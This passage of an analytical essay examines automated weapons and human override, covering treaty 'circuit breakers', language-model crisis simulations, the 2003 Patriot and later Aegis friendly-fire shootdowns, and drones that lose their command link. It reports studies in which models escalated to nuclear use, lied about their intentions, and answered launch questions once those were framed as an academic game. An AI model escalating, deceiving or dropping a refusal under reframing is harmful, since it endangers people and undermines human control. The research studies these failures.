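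With active defences, a lone violator wastes its weapons against an opponent that can shoot them down, and a lone obeyer suffers little. Obeying now scores higher than violating, by 0 to −1 against an obedient rival and by −1 to −3 against a violator. But the defences have to be good enough. If improving them moved the scores in a straight line from the first column to the third, violating would still score higher against an obedient rival until the scores had moved two-thirds of the way.

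Repeated halts could also encourage obedience. Suppose both governments obey until one cheats, and neither obeys again after that. With the scores in the first column, the government that cheats gains 2 once and then loses 3 at every later halt. Obeying is the better choice as long as the chance of another halt is at least 40 per cent each time, and a breaker with five false trips a year would easily meet that condition. But some halts matter far more than others, so a government could obey during the false trips and then cheat on the day it invades.

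### Telling attack from defence

Leaving defences active requires a rule for what counts as defence. The rule would clearly include a ship's system for shooting down incoming missiles and exclude a drone that hunts for tanks behind enemy lines, but many weapons are harder to classify. A long-range anti-aircraft missile can protect a city or shoot down planes over a neighbour's territory, and the surest way to protect troops from a rocket launcher is often to destroy it.

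The treaty could define defence by place, so that during a pause weapons may fire only at targets over their own side's territory. Outsiders could often check this from the wreckage. The rule would fail in places such as Taiwan or the South China Sea, where the two sides disagree about whose territory it is.

The partial pause has another flaw if surveillance and defence both continue. Surveillance drones would keep flying towards the enemy, and the enemy's air defences would keep shooting at them. The patrol drones and radars described earlier could also keep provoking each other through their programmed reactions during the pause, because neither side's commanders would see their own side's actions as offensive. *Computer Says War*, an article on AI and the decision to go to war, treats automated self-defence as one of two ways AI could enter a state's decision to use force, the other being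 software that advises leaders.

Compliance would also be hard to check. Chemical weapons inspectors can count shells and watch their destruction, but a breaker is software, so a state could show inspectors one version and load another the next day. Opening the code would also show a rival where the threshold lies and how to trip the breaker. Even an honest government might be wrong about which software its weapons are running, as Knight Capital was about its eighth server.

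It is easier to see whether attacks have stopped than to know why one has continued. A strike ten minutes into the pause might be a deliberate violation, but it might equally come from a drone that never received the signal, or from an ordinary gun crew, because only AI systems would have the breaker. The two governments could ask each other if they had a channel they trusted. Otherwise each would have to guess, and a wrong guess would end the arrangement that gives each side a reason to keep obeying the pauses.

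### Evidence from simulated crises

Whether a breaker is worth these difficulties depends partly on how likely a flash war is. The evidence comes mostly from games, and many recent ones use large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, as players.

*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a game in which AI players led two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, with a long-running border dispute. In the first version, the players chose their own aims and avoided war, but staged nuclear demonstrations. League and Dawson, analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons. The players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. In a third version, Red had the explicit objective of settling the dispute on its own terms, and nuclear weapons were launched.

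They suggest that escalation may come from the goals a game sets rather than the models' own tendencies, but they ran each version only a few times and say they cannot tell. If they are right, the finding is not very reassuring about military systems, because armed forces generally give their systems objectives. It would also fit Brown, Gould and Hamilton's view that software escalates because it is given the goal of winning.

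A much larger study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), came out in August 2026, a month before their essay. It tested eight models on 151 scenarios written by experts. The researchers asked each question five times, varied the country the model was advising, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models chose among doing nothing, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear weapons.

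Every model chose nuclear use in under 2 per cent of its answers on escalation, but nuclear threats were more common. Threats and use together ranged from 8 per cent of answers for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Across all the models, the combined share averaged 31 per cent when they advised North Korea and 10 per cent when they advised the United States. Some of that gap may reflect real differences in doctrine.

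The models were also inconsistent, giving the same answer in all five runs to only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. For 24 per cent of the questions, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. This is a problem for the simulations that Brown, Gould and Hamilton want, because a breaker that trips in one run of a simulated crisis may not trip in the next. Testers would need many runs to test it.

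Jensen and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They had no human answers for comparison. Each question was multiple choice with no follow-up, so a model could not ask for more information or send the rival a private message. Their findings apply only to the versions they tested, and only in English. They cite research in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when reasoning in Japanese.

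Framing can also affect whether a model will engage with a decision about nuclear launch. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) used a game in which two fictional countries compete for a resource called "oranium" and only one of them has nuclear weapons. Several of the nine models tested refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch, but all nine took part when the same decision was presented as a move in an academic game.

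The most alarming results come from *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, February 2026). Three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played 21 games as leaders of rival nuclear superpowers. Each turn, both sides chose simultaneously from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each side also announced what it intended to do, and could lie.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. When one side took a step at the nuclear level, the other de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

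Payne also built accidents into the games. Occasionally the program replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that player knew it was unintended. This happened in 86 per cent of the games. All-out nuclear war broke out three times, and in two of those cases GPT-5.2 had chosen a lesser (though still extreme) step that an accident turned into full-scale war. A breaker that detected the faulty order would have helped in those two cases, but one that relied on a measure of the fighting could not have distinguished the accident from a deliberate attack, and neither could the opponent.

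GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. Payne cautions that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so he cannot fully separate their effect from that of the story. Still, the pattern resembles the magnet effect in markets. A leader who sees the metric approaching its limit faces a similar deadline, and might attack while still able to.

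League and Dawson's players wrote their own moves, whereas Payne's chose from a list, which may explain some of the difference between the results. An earlier study, *Human vs. Machine* (2024), compared 107 national security experts with simulated players in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and their choices depended strongly on how the designers framed the scenario.

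All these studies test language models as leaders or advisers who make one decision at a time. They are therefore relevant to software that would advise commanders, but they provide little evidence about how thousands of weapons would react to one another in a flash war.

An older game comes closer to that. In *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), the American research institute RAND reported on a wargame about a future crisis in Asia, in which the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance China, the region's dominant power. All four countries had autonomous systems, as lead author Yuna Wong explained in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020). The speed of those systems did lead to inadvertent escalation.

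This was a single wargame with no real weapons, and RAND calls its report exploratory. It shows that experts found such escalation plausible, but not how often it would happen. The players signaled resolve by changing how much autonomy their systems had. If governments could switch their circuit breakers off, they might do so for the same reason, at the worst point in a crisis.

### The sceptics' case

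Governments have so far kept machines from deciding whether to use nuclear weapons. Jensen and colleagues note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that people will stay in control of that decision. War on the Rocks, a military affairs website, describes a consensus among nuclear powers, at least for now, against automating a retaliatory launch. So even if drones started a fight by themselves, political leaders would still decide whether it became a nuclear war.

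History also gives the sceptics some support. Horowitz and colleagues know of no war that began by accident. They write that accidents have often raised tensions between states but have not led to escalation, and that automation can give leaders more time in a crisis by processing information faster. The amount of writing about flash wars is only weak evidence that they are likely. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, observes that most of the new literature on AI and war concentrates on risks and ethics, and gives less attention to how AI might help states bargain.

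However, the record is less reassuring than it looks. Payne points out that the world has only 80 years of experience with nuclear weapons, and that the record would look very different if any crisis on it had ended in their use. The people making decisions in those crises also had slower machines. A leader can keep formal control while approving whatever the software recommends, a habit that Horowitz and colleagues call automation bias.

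Physical limits are another reason for doubt. Knight Capital's faulty program could have kept trading for as long as the firm had credit, but weapons run out. The forty drones that dived at the relief trucks, one every five seconds, would all be gone in a little over three minutes, and reloading takes people and lorries. Large forces also move slowly. An aircraft carrier at 30 knots covers about 1,300 kilometres in a day, so governments can usually see a large war coming and have time to debate it.

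But in those three minutes a missile at three times the speed of sound can fly about 180 kilometres, far enough to reach a warship over the horizon and kill hundreds of people. Leaders would then have hours to think, but under pressure to retaliate. On this view, a flash war is more likely to be a short burst of violence that starts a dangerous crisis than a whole war that machines fight by themselves.

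The proposed escalation metric would do little about such a burst, which could end before the number of combatants or fronts rose. Those numbers grow over hours or days, when people have time to order a halt themselves. To stop a burst, a breaker would have to count launches or hits, as the drone swarm's rule of five attacks in thirty seconds did. A military could build that into its own weapons without waiting for a treaty, if it were willing to be the only side that paused.

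## Human override in practice: the Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Armed forces already rely on human operators who can refuse to fire, a safeguard that needs no treaty. Crews of the US Army's Patriot air-defence system had that power during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, but they still shot down two aircraft from their own side, killing three airmen. In a third incident, an American pilot fired on a Patriot radar.

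### How a Patriot battery decides to fire

A Patriot battery has a radar, several missile launchers and a truck-mounted control station where two soldiers sit at screens. A battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), a memoir by an Army psychologist who had worked on the system since the late 1970s, divides an engagement into four steps.

1. The radar detects an object, and the software classifies it from its flight path and other features. It might be an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars.
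2. The crew judges whether the object is hostile, using anything it knows from outside the system. It can also send an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a radio signal that a friendly aircraft's equipment answers automatically.
3. Someone or something decides to fire. In semi-automatic mode the system holds fire until an operator authorises the attack. In automatic mode it fires unless an operator halts it.
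4. The missile flies to its target, and an operator can still abort it on the way.

A 2004 MIT OpenCourseWare presentation allows 20 seconds for detecting an enemy launch. The officer in charge then has to check the predicted impact point and the IFF reply.

Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American defence against nuclear missiles that the Army deployed briefly in the 1970s. Safeguard was designed to intercept missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where its software can mistake aircraft for missiles. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode.

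That changed in the Gulf War of 1991, when crews switched to automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles, which came in too fast for people to manage each step. Hawley thinks the war left the Army overconfident. In 1992 he wrote a paper warning against relying on the automatic mode, but in the following years the Army cut its operators' training and assigned less experienced crews.

### The Tornado, 23 March

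At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew's display showed it as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at their battery. The crew sent an IFF query, got no answer and fired, killing the Tornado's pilot and navigator. The crew had about one minute to decide, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the Royal Air Force inquiry.

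The crew had almost no other information to check the symbol on the screen against. The Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, probably a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted IFF code, but the battery had not loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio. The soldiers launched the missile themselves, but the inquiry described the battery as operating "autonomously" because it had no direct contact with headquarters.

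The Patriot crew could have stopped the engagement by waiting. The software defined anti-radiation missiles very broadly because it had to cover types from all over the world, including many that Iraq did not have. The Tornado fitted the definition only while it was descending in a certain way, and the inquiry found that the software would probably have reclassified it as its path changed. But if the missile had been real, the crew might have died because they waited. Their rules allowed them to fire in self-defence, and their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The American investigation found no negligence, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

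### The F-16 that fired back

Two days later an American F-16 pilot fired a missile at a Patriot battery because he believed its radar had targeted him. The missile damaged the radar but hurt nobody, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*, citing an official review, reported that the Patriot had mistakenly tracked his aircraft.

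That review, by the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, adds that the pilot mistook the battery for an enemy missile site. The full report is classified, and the public summary omits what warning he saw and how many seconds he had. Only the pilot, not the Patriot's crew, could have stopped the attack, and he thought he was defending himself. The incident resembles the imagined case of patrol drones and radars provoking each other, except that one side was a person.

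### The Navy F/A-18, 2 April

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted an additional check before any launch. According to Hawley, they had batteries put their launchers on standby while the rest of the system stayed in automatic mode. The launchers could not fire until someone ordered them back to ready.

Just after midnight on 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying his F/A-18 back to an aircraft carrier when two Patriot batteries near Karbala reported an incoming Iraqi missile. *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004) gives the most detailed account of what their screens showed. Unnamed Army sources told Robert Riggs, a television reporter who had been embedded with the battalion, that the display showed a ballistic missile launched from inside Iraq and about to land on one of the batteries.

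With seconds left, an officer at battalion headquarters gave the order, as Hawley quotes it, "Bring your launchers to ready." The battery was in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so returning the launchers to ready also fired two missiles. Navy officials told White's father that White saw the missiles and tried to evade them, but that they destroyed his aircraft in less than ten seconds.

Hawley writes that the officer wanted only to prepare and either did not know or had forgotten that the battery was in automatic mode. By that account, the restart rule failed because the order that ended the halt also fired the weapon.

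The official investigation's summary, as quoted by NBC News, confirms that headquarters ordered the battery to launch status and that soldiers violated the procedures for doing so. But it also says that the staff "had to quickly launch a countermissile", which suggests that they meant to fire. Only Hawley reports that the officer did not mean to, and he was writing fourteen years later. In *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), he had instead dated the standby practice to after both shootdowns. It is well established that the order led to the launch, but less certain that the launch was unintended. In either case, the restart included no separate step at which someone had to approve the target.

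Before the launch, someone could have opened a display of the object's flight data, which would have shown whether it was moving at the speed of a missile or of an aircraft. Riggs's sources said that the Patriots fired before anyone had checked. After the launch, the officer could have aborted the attack, and an Army board recommended a reprimand because he did not. Hawley considers this unfair. The officer would have had under ten seconds to doubt a target that two batteries had reported and order the abort.

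Checking the speed might not have helped, because it is unclear what the radar was tracking. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reported the official conclusion that both batteries and headquarters had mistaken White's aircraft for a missile, and Hawley wrote the same in 2011. By 2017 he had a different explanation, that radar interference had created a track where there was no object, and that the Patriot missile's seeker, finding nothing there, had locked on to the nearby F/A-18. A false track could have shown a missile's speed. The battalion's data recorders were not working that night, according to Riggs, so the question may never be settled.

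### Three ways to hold fire

The Defense Science Board judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success overall, since the batteries had engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. It found three main faults behind the friendly-fire incidents:

- The encrypted IFF system "performed very poorly", as it had in many earlier exercises.
- Air-defence systems shared too little information, which left a battery very much on its own.
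- Patriot's largely automatic way of operating suited heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile the batteries engaged.

Because of that ratio, even a very low error rate was dangerous. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and Patriots shot down two aircraft, or roughly one per 20,000 sorties. But those two shootdowns were 18 per cent of the eleven engagements by American batteries. The hypothetical battlefield breaker, whose false trips outnumbered real escalations, had the same problem.

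The board recommended repairing the IFF system, setting up safe corridors for returning aircraft and giving operators more control, which would require new software, displays and training. By then the armed forces had tried a second way of holding fire, and they later tried a third.

| | Launchers on standby | Air Force permission | Weapon Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it began | After the Tornado's loss, on Hawley's 2017 account | After the F/A-18's loss | In the years after the war |
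| What prevents a launch | The launchers cannot fire | Patriot units have no authority to fire, even in self-defence | The software waits for an operator's consent |
| What allows one | An order to return launchers to ready | Specific approval from Air Force controllers | Consent to attack a particular track |
| Main weakness | In automatic mode, the order can itself cause a launch | Approval may take longer than a ballistic missile's flight | The operator may consent because the screen says "missile" |

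The Air Force's rule stopped the accidents by taking Patriot almost entirely out of combat. No Patriot fired again during the invasion, and luckily the Iraqis launched no more ballistic missiles. The Air Force still held that authority when Hawley wrote in 2017.

Weapon Safe comes closest to fixing the restart rule. Like standby, it keeps the launchers from firing automatically, but it requires an operator to approve each attack, so an order to get ready no longer also serves as an order to fire.

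### Why crews accept the machine's judgement

An operator's consent adds little if automation bias leads them to approve whatever the machine recommends. Hawley's team at the Army Research Laboratory identified this bias as a main cause of the shootdowns, and in Armed Forces Journal he cites research that links it to uncritical decisions and lapses in monitoring. It can make people miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm, or act on a false alarm that other information contradicts.

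Part of the problem, according to Hawley, is that operators who no longer do the work by hand gradually lose the skill to do it and their sense of what is happening, so they are slow to take over in an emergency. The general in charge of the Army's air defence described the work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic."

Training made this worse. The Army's own board criticised it for relying on rote drills, and an American platoon leader quoted in *Anatomy of a Fratricide* (Shukla, 2026) similarly complained that "all it trains you to do is just react."

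If Riggs is right, other Patriot crews did override the system. A few weeks before the invasion, he was in a battalion command post when the symbol of an incoming missile appeared. An employee of Raytheon, the Patriot's manufacturer, burst in shouting "Don't shoot!" The soldiers said afterwards that they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18.

On the night White died, officers at a battery about 100 miles to the south saw his companion's aircraft appear on their screen as a missile. They had orders to launch but waited to study the flight data, and the aircraft survived. The next day, the battery involved in White's death lost contact with headquarters while its screen showed fifteen missiles at once. Its officers had the authority to fire but did not, because they no longer trusted the system. Riggs's sources believed the symbols represented friendly aircraft.

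These cases suggest that people can override a machine when they have a reason to doubt it and time to act on that doubt. We cannot tell from them how much automation bias contributed to the shootdowns. The southern battery was farther from the front and had more time to decide, so its officers may have been no more sceptical than those who shot down White. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had no IFF reply and poor communications, and might have fired even if it had judged the evidence carefully.

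Firing quickly can be a reasonable choice even for a crew that knows the system makes mistakes. Suppose a real missile would kill twenty soldiers, a friendly jet carries two people, and nine out of eleven symbols shown as missiles are real missiles, as in the American engagements of 2003. Firing at once would kill an average of 0.36 people per symbol (2/11 × 2). A check that identified every friendly jet would prevent those deaths, but if it made the crew fire too late at one real missile in forty, an average of 0.41 soldiers would die per symbol (9/11 × 1/40 × 20). The check saves lives overall only if it causes the crew to miss fewer than about one real missile in 45.

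Telling such a crew to be more careful would therefore do little good. A display that let them answer the question in two seconds instead of ten would help. A reliable IFF system would also help, because it would remove many of the false symbols before the crew had to judge them.

### When the crew makes the mistake

The best-known case of the opposite error involved Aegis, the combat system on US Navy cruisers and destroyers. Aegis combines radar tracking with weapons control and can fire automatically, but it also has a kill switch, a physical firing-inhibit switch that blocks launches regardless of the software's output. The switch helps only if someone aboard realises that the ship should not fire.

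On 3 July 1988, the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, took off from a nearby airport. Members of the crew mistook it for a fighter and reported that it was descending towards the ship, although Aegis had tracked it correctly and showed it climbing. The captain chose to fire, and all 290 people on the airliner died. The mistake arose among the people reading and reporting the Aegis data under stress.

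Keeping a person in charge of each launch does not by itself prevent mistaken shootdowns. In a more recent case involving Aegis, faulty equipment and human error combined. In December 2024, during attacks by the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down one American F/A-18 over the Red Sea and narrowly missed another. The ship's captain decided to fire.

The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes the Navy's investigation. The ship's IFF system and data link had been failing for weeks, and the sailors on watch did not know the IFF system was down. They mistook the returning jets for Houthi cruise missiles. The first jet's two crew members ejected before the missile struck, and the second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the second jet.

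The investigation also shows how slowly an order to stop can come. The Gettysburg fired both missiles within about a minute, and during that minute someone called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." The ship had also targeted a third jet but did not fire on it. The battle watch captain, the officer supervising the fight, gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). Although an inhibit switch takes only a moment to turn, people needed longer to understand what was happening than the ship needed to fire twice.

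Fighter pilots can also cause friendly-fire incidents. In March 2026, during the American campaign against Iran, Kuwaiti forces shot down three US F-15Es. All six crew members survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) at first attributed the shootdowns to Kuwaiti air defences, but Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* later reported that suspicion had fallen on a Kuwaiti fighter.

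### Can training and slower defaults restore the override?

People who work on these systems reply that override failed in 2003 because the Army had neglected it. Crews had too little practice with unusual cases, their displays made checking slow, and the system fired by default. All three can change, and the Army has changed some of them. Patriot trainees now practise situations like those of 2003 and learn how to question the software's classification of a target.

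Hawley's team also tested training built around difficult cases, with expert operators as instructors and soldiers from a working Patriot unit as students. In Armed Forces Journal he reports good results on every measure, but he gives no figures, and the team was judging a programme it had helped design. Units later bought the new training equipment, but the Army did little to adopt the teaching method that went with it.

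Hawley wrote in 2017 that errors like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of new Patriot software, especially when events departed from the script. He argues that operators need several years of full-time work to become competent, and that the Army moves them to other posts too soon. He concludes that a badly trained crew turns an automated weapon into a fully automatic one, even if the rules require human control. Pentagon rules on the design of operators' controls can make good decisions easier, but operators still need experience to make them.

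After the Gettysburg incident, the Navy put much of its effort into fixing equipment. Officials told The War Zone that it had spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis, including an IFF problem that also affected other ships. It also started 15 training initiatives. These measures address the causes its investigators found, but the officials have not yet offered evidence that crews now make fewer mistakes.

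Even Hawley would want an automatic mode alongside slower defaults, because operators who have to approve every shot may let some missiles through when dozens of ballistic missiles arrive together. A battery could require consent in ordinary conditions and switch to automatic when a large attack begins. But somebody would then have to decide within seconds whether the attack is real, and everyone who gives orders to the battery would have to know which mode it is in.

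## Drones that cannot receive an order to stop

People who fly armed drones depend on a radio link that can fail, whereas the Patriot crews of 2003 sat at the controls of their weapons and could have stopped a launch by hand.

On 13 September 2009, controllers in the United States lost control of an armed MQ-9 Reaper, an uncrewed attack aircraft, over Afghanistan, and it stayed on a course that would have taken it out of the country. The U.S. Air Force's *Reaper crashes in Afghanistan* reports that a crewed aircraft brought it down in the remote north, where it hit a mountain with no reported harm to civilians. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15E Helped Bring Down Errant MQ-9*, citing leaked Pentagon documents, adds that the Reaper was heading for Tajikistan when a missile from an F-15E fighter knocked out its engine, and that the controller regained control at the last minute and steered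 it into the mountainside.

Smithsonian magazine's *Robot airplane goes AWOL, gets shot down* reports that no pilot had had to shoot down a runaway drone before. An Air Force spokesman told the magazine that the order came only after controllers had tried everything else. They had time because the drone was alone, on a steady course and some way from the border. A fighter could not have shot down the forty small drones that dived at the relief trucks in the earlier example.

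### What a drone does when its link fails

A drone that loses its link usually circles for a while in case the link returns, then flies home along a stored route. Near the airfield, it may land by itself or circle until a local crew can take over by short-range radio. It is unclear why the Reaper did not turn back. Harwood reported at the time, in *USAF Shoots Down Out-of-Control Reaper Over Northern Afghanistan*, that the Air Force did not know how its operators had lost control.

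A stored route also has to be up to date. An accident report from the U.S. Department of Defense describes another MQ-9, which stopped sending data to its crew after a distant mission crew had handed it over to the crew at the airfield. About a minute later, the airfield crew followed the correct emergency procedure and cut their own signal to the aircraft so that it would start its stored plan. The pilot had tried to send a new plan suited to the landing, but the aircraft never received it. It followed the old plan, which still contained every waypoint from the mission, and flew away from the airfield. It did not have enough fuel to visit them all and crashed on the way.

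Two Predators, which are smaller armed drones, also failed to return in the spring of 2009. One crashed in April with a Hellfire missile on board, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force officials release MQ-1 accident report* (2009). The other vanished in May, and Air Combat Command, which investigated for the Air Force, could not find a crash site. These cases show that flying home takes fuel, a sensible route and a working aircraft, and that a drone may lose one of these along with its link. They do not show how often the stored plan fails, because accident reports leave out every drone that lost contact and returned safely.

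### Two attacks without an operator

In June 2026 Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, told New Scientist that ten of his quadcopters had killed Russian soldiers near Bakhmut two years earlier, with no person choosing the targets. The drones flew towards the front for about ten minutes, covering three to five kilometres, then switched to a mode in which software looked for targets and attacked them, according to iDNES.cz's *AI drony samy určí, kdo zemře*. Nobody could watch the attack or call it off, because "There is no connection to the drone at all", as Kokhanovskyy is quoted saying in Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers*.

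Nearly all of this account relies on the word of Kokhanovskyy, who has a commercial interest in selling drones. Niles's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* reports that the quadcopters sent back no video, so his company later flew piloted drones over the area and found two dead soldiers and a wrecked truck. Because this was an active front, something else could have killed the soldiers. The Ukrainian military did not answer the magazine's questions, and officials said that people always make the final decision. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that weapons without a communications link leave few operator logs or video feeds, so outsiders may never be able to verify what happened.

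That summer, Mykhailo Fedorov, who had recently lost his post as Ukraine's defence minister, said that Ukrainian quadcopters had killed Russian soldiers in autonomous mode as early as 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. His statement gives the claim some support, though he may have meant the same test.

There is more physical evidence about a Russian attack on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. On 6 July 2026 a small fixed-wing drone called a Molniya exploded near a petrol station and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of an investigation by The New York Times, lists what Ukrainian investigators found when they examined this drone and others like it:

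- The drones carried cameras but had no antennas for contact with an operator.
- The drone that killed the three people was flying in a group of about six, and none of them was transmitting.
- Inside the drones were Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers, which cost a few hundred dollars.
- The minicomputer's contents were not encrypted. Investigators could read the terrain images that kept the drone on course, and the code that showed which kinds of object it had been trained to attack.

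From this they concluded that Russian operators had sent the drone to the petrol station and that its software then picked an aiming point there, probably the propane tanks. The drone never reached the tanks. According to Tom's Hardware, it failed to clear an apartment building, struck a wall and blew up near people sheltering below.

These findings are not equally firm, and the investigators all came from one side of the war. The newspaper's reporters photographed the minicomputers in two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed what they were, but Meduza notes that the article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the civilians. The code shows what the software could attack, but not which targets it selected that day. Mediafax's *Dezvăluire. Rușii folosesc drone complet autonome, invizibile pentru detectoare și interferențele electromagnetice* describes a different computer in a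 recovered Molniya, so Russia may be flying more than one version, or someone may have misidentified a part.

The claim that the drone had no antenna is better supported. Digi24's *O dronă rusă de tip „Molniya”, utilizată în atacul asupra Ucrainei* reports that Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist who advises the Ukrainian defence ministry, had already published a picture of a Molniya with only a camera and a computer. Without an antenna, the drone could not have received an order to stop, whether its software was choosing targets or just following a route. Even a perfect check on its choice of target would not have saved the three people, because the drone killed them by flying into a wall.

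### Why jamming leads armies to remove the link

Most attack drones in Ukraine have needed a pilot, and the pilot needs a radio link that the other side can jam. The armies first responded with software that takes over for the last part of the flight. The pilot picks a target and the software locks on to it, so jamming near the target no longer stops the drone. Meduza reports that until now this was the only way either side had used machine vision on a large scale.

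But the pilot still has to get the drone close enough to pick a target, so a jammer with a longer range can defeat it. Removing the link solves that problem and also makes the drone harder to notice, because many Ukrainian detectors pick up control signals. "A drone detector no longer saves you", Beskrestnov warned. International Business Times Australia's *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* reports that Ukrainian intelligence thinks Russia's V2U navigates by comparing its camera's view with stored pictures of the ground because Ukraine so often disrupts satellite navigation.

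An army that does this gives up its ability to recall the weapon, unless it fits the drone with a receive-only radio for stop orders. Such a radio gives off no signal for a detector to find, but it would add a little weight and cost, and the enemy could jam it or might learn to send false orders through it. A commander who never expects to call off an attack will see little reason to fit one.

The people of Zaporizhzhia cannot jam these drones, so they rely on physical barriers. Tom's Hardware describes about 240 miles of netting, and plastic sheets propped at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition. If the sheets work, the drone may keep searching for something else it recognises.

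### Stop on command or continue on permission

Designers can build a drone with a receiver to run until it receives a stop command, or to run only while it keeps receiving permission. Jamming leaves the first kind running and halts the second.

Suppose a commander wants to call off 100 attacking drones that stop on command. A transmitter repeats the order once a second, but because of jamming, each attempt has a 0.2 probability of reaching any given drone. The probability that a drone misses ten attempts in a row is 0.8^10, or about 0.107, so about 11 drones are still attacking after ten seconds and about one after twenty. If the enemy strengthens the jamming until one attempt in twenty gets through, about 60 drones are still attacking after ten seconds, and if nothing gets through, all 100 are.

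Now suppose the drones need permission to continue. The transmitter sends a permission every second, and every ten seconds each drone checks whether it has received one since the last check and stops if it hasn't. To stop the attack, the commander ends the transmissions, and every drone stops within twenty seconds, however bad the jamming is. Some drones may take more than ten seconds because a drone that received a permission just after one check will pass the next check and stop at the one after that.

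Drones that need permission to continue can also stop by mistake when the commander wants the attack to go on. Under the original jamming, a drone has the same 11 per cent chance at each check of having missed all ten permissions, which makes it stop. With six checks a minute, about half the force (49 per cent) would wrongly drop out of a one-minute attack. An enemy who can jam the link completely can halt the whole force within twenty seconds.

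Lengthening the timer so that the drones check every thirty seconds lowers the chance of a wrong stop to about 1 in 800 per check. But the drones may then keep attacking for up to a minute after the commander withdraws permission, and a swarm that hits a truck every five seconds could destroy about twelve more trucks in that time.

These figures assume that each attempt succeeds or fails independently, but a drone behind a hill or close to a jammer may miss every message for minutes. A stop-on-command system could therefore leave the last few drones attacking for much longer than the calculation suggests, while a continue-on-permission system would stop those drones by mistake, however long its timer was.

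The MQ-9 already works partly on permission, since its crew could make it fly a stored route home by cutting their own signal. That suits a reusable aircraft. When a cheap attack drone faces heavy jamming, an army has a strong military reason to prefer that it stop only on command or have no receiver at all. A proposed US ban on autonomous targeting after lost contact would work against that preference.

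An army could reduce the harm from a mistaken stop by choosing a mild safe state. If a drone holds fire and circles when it stops receiving permissions, then resumes when a valid one arrives, a short burst of jamming delays the attack without ending it. However, the drone has to survive while it circles, and its battery keeps draining.

### Limits that need no link

Once jamming has cut a drone off, its operators can influence it only through what they entered before launch, as *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) notes in a discussion of legal responsibility. Those inputs can limit how long the drone searches for targets, where it searches and how much it can destroy.

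A time limit keeps a drone from hunting for hours after the battle has moved on. But the limit has to include the flight to the front, so the time left for searching varies with the wind. Suppose the flight normally takes ten minutes, as it did near Bakhmut, and the operators set a limit of fifteen minutes from launch, which leaves five minutes to search. A tailwind that halved the flight time would leave ten, and a headwind that doubled it would send the drone home before it reached the front. The limit also doesn't prevent mistakes made before it expires, and the swarm in the earlier example would hit about 36 trucks in three minutes.

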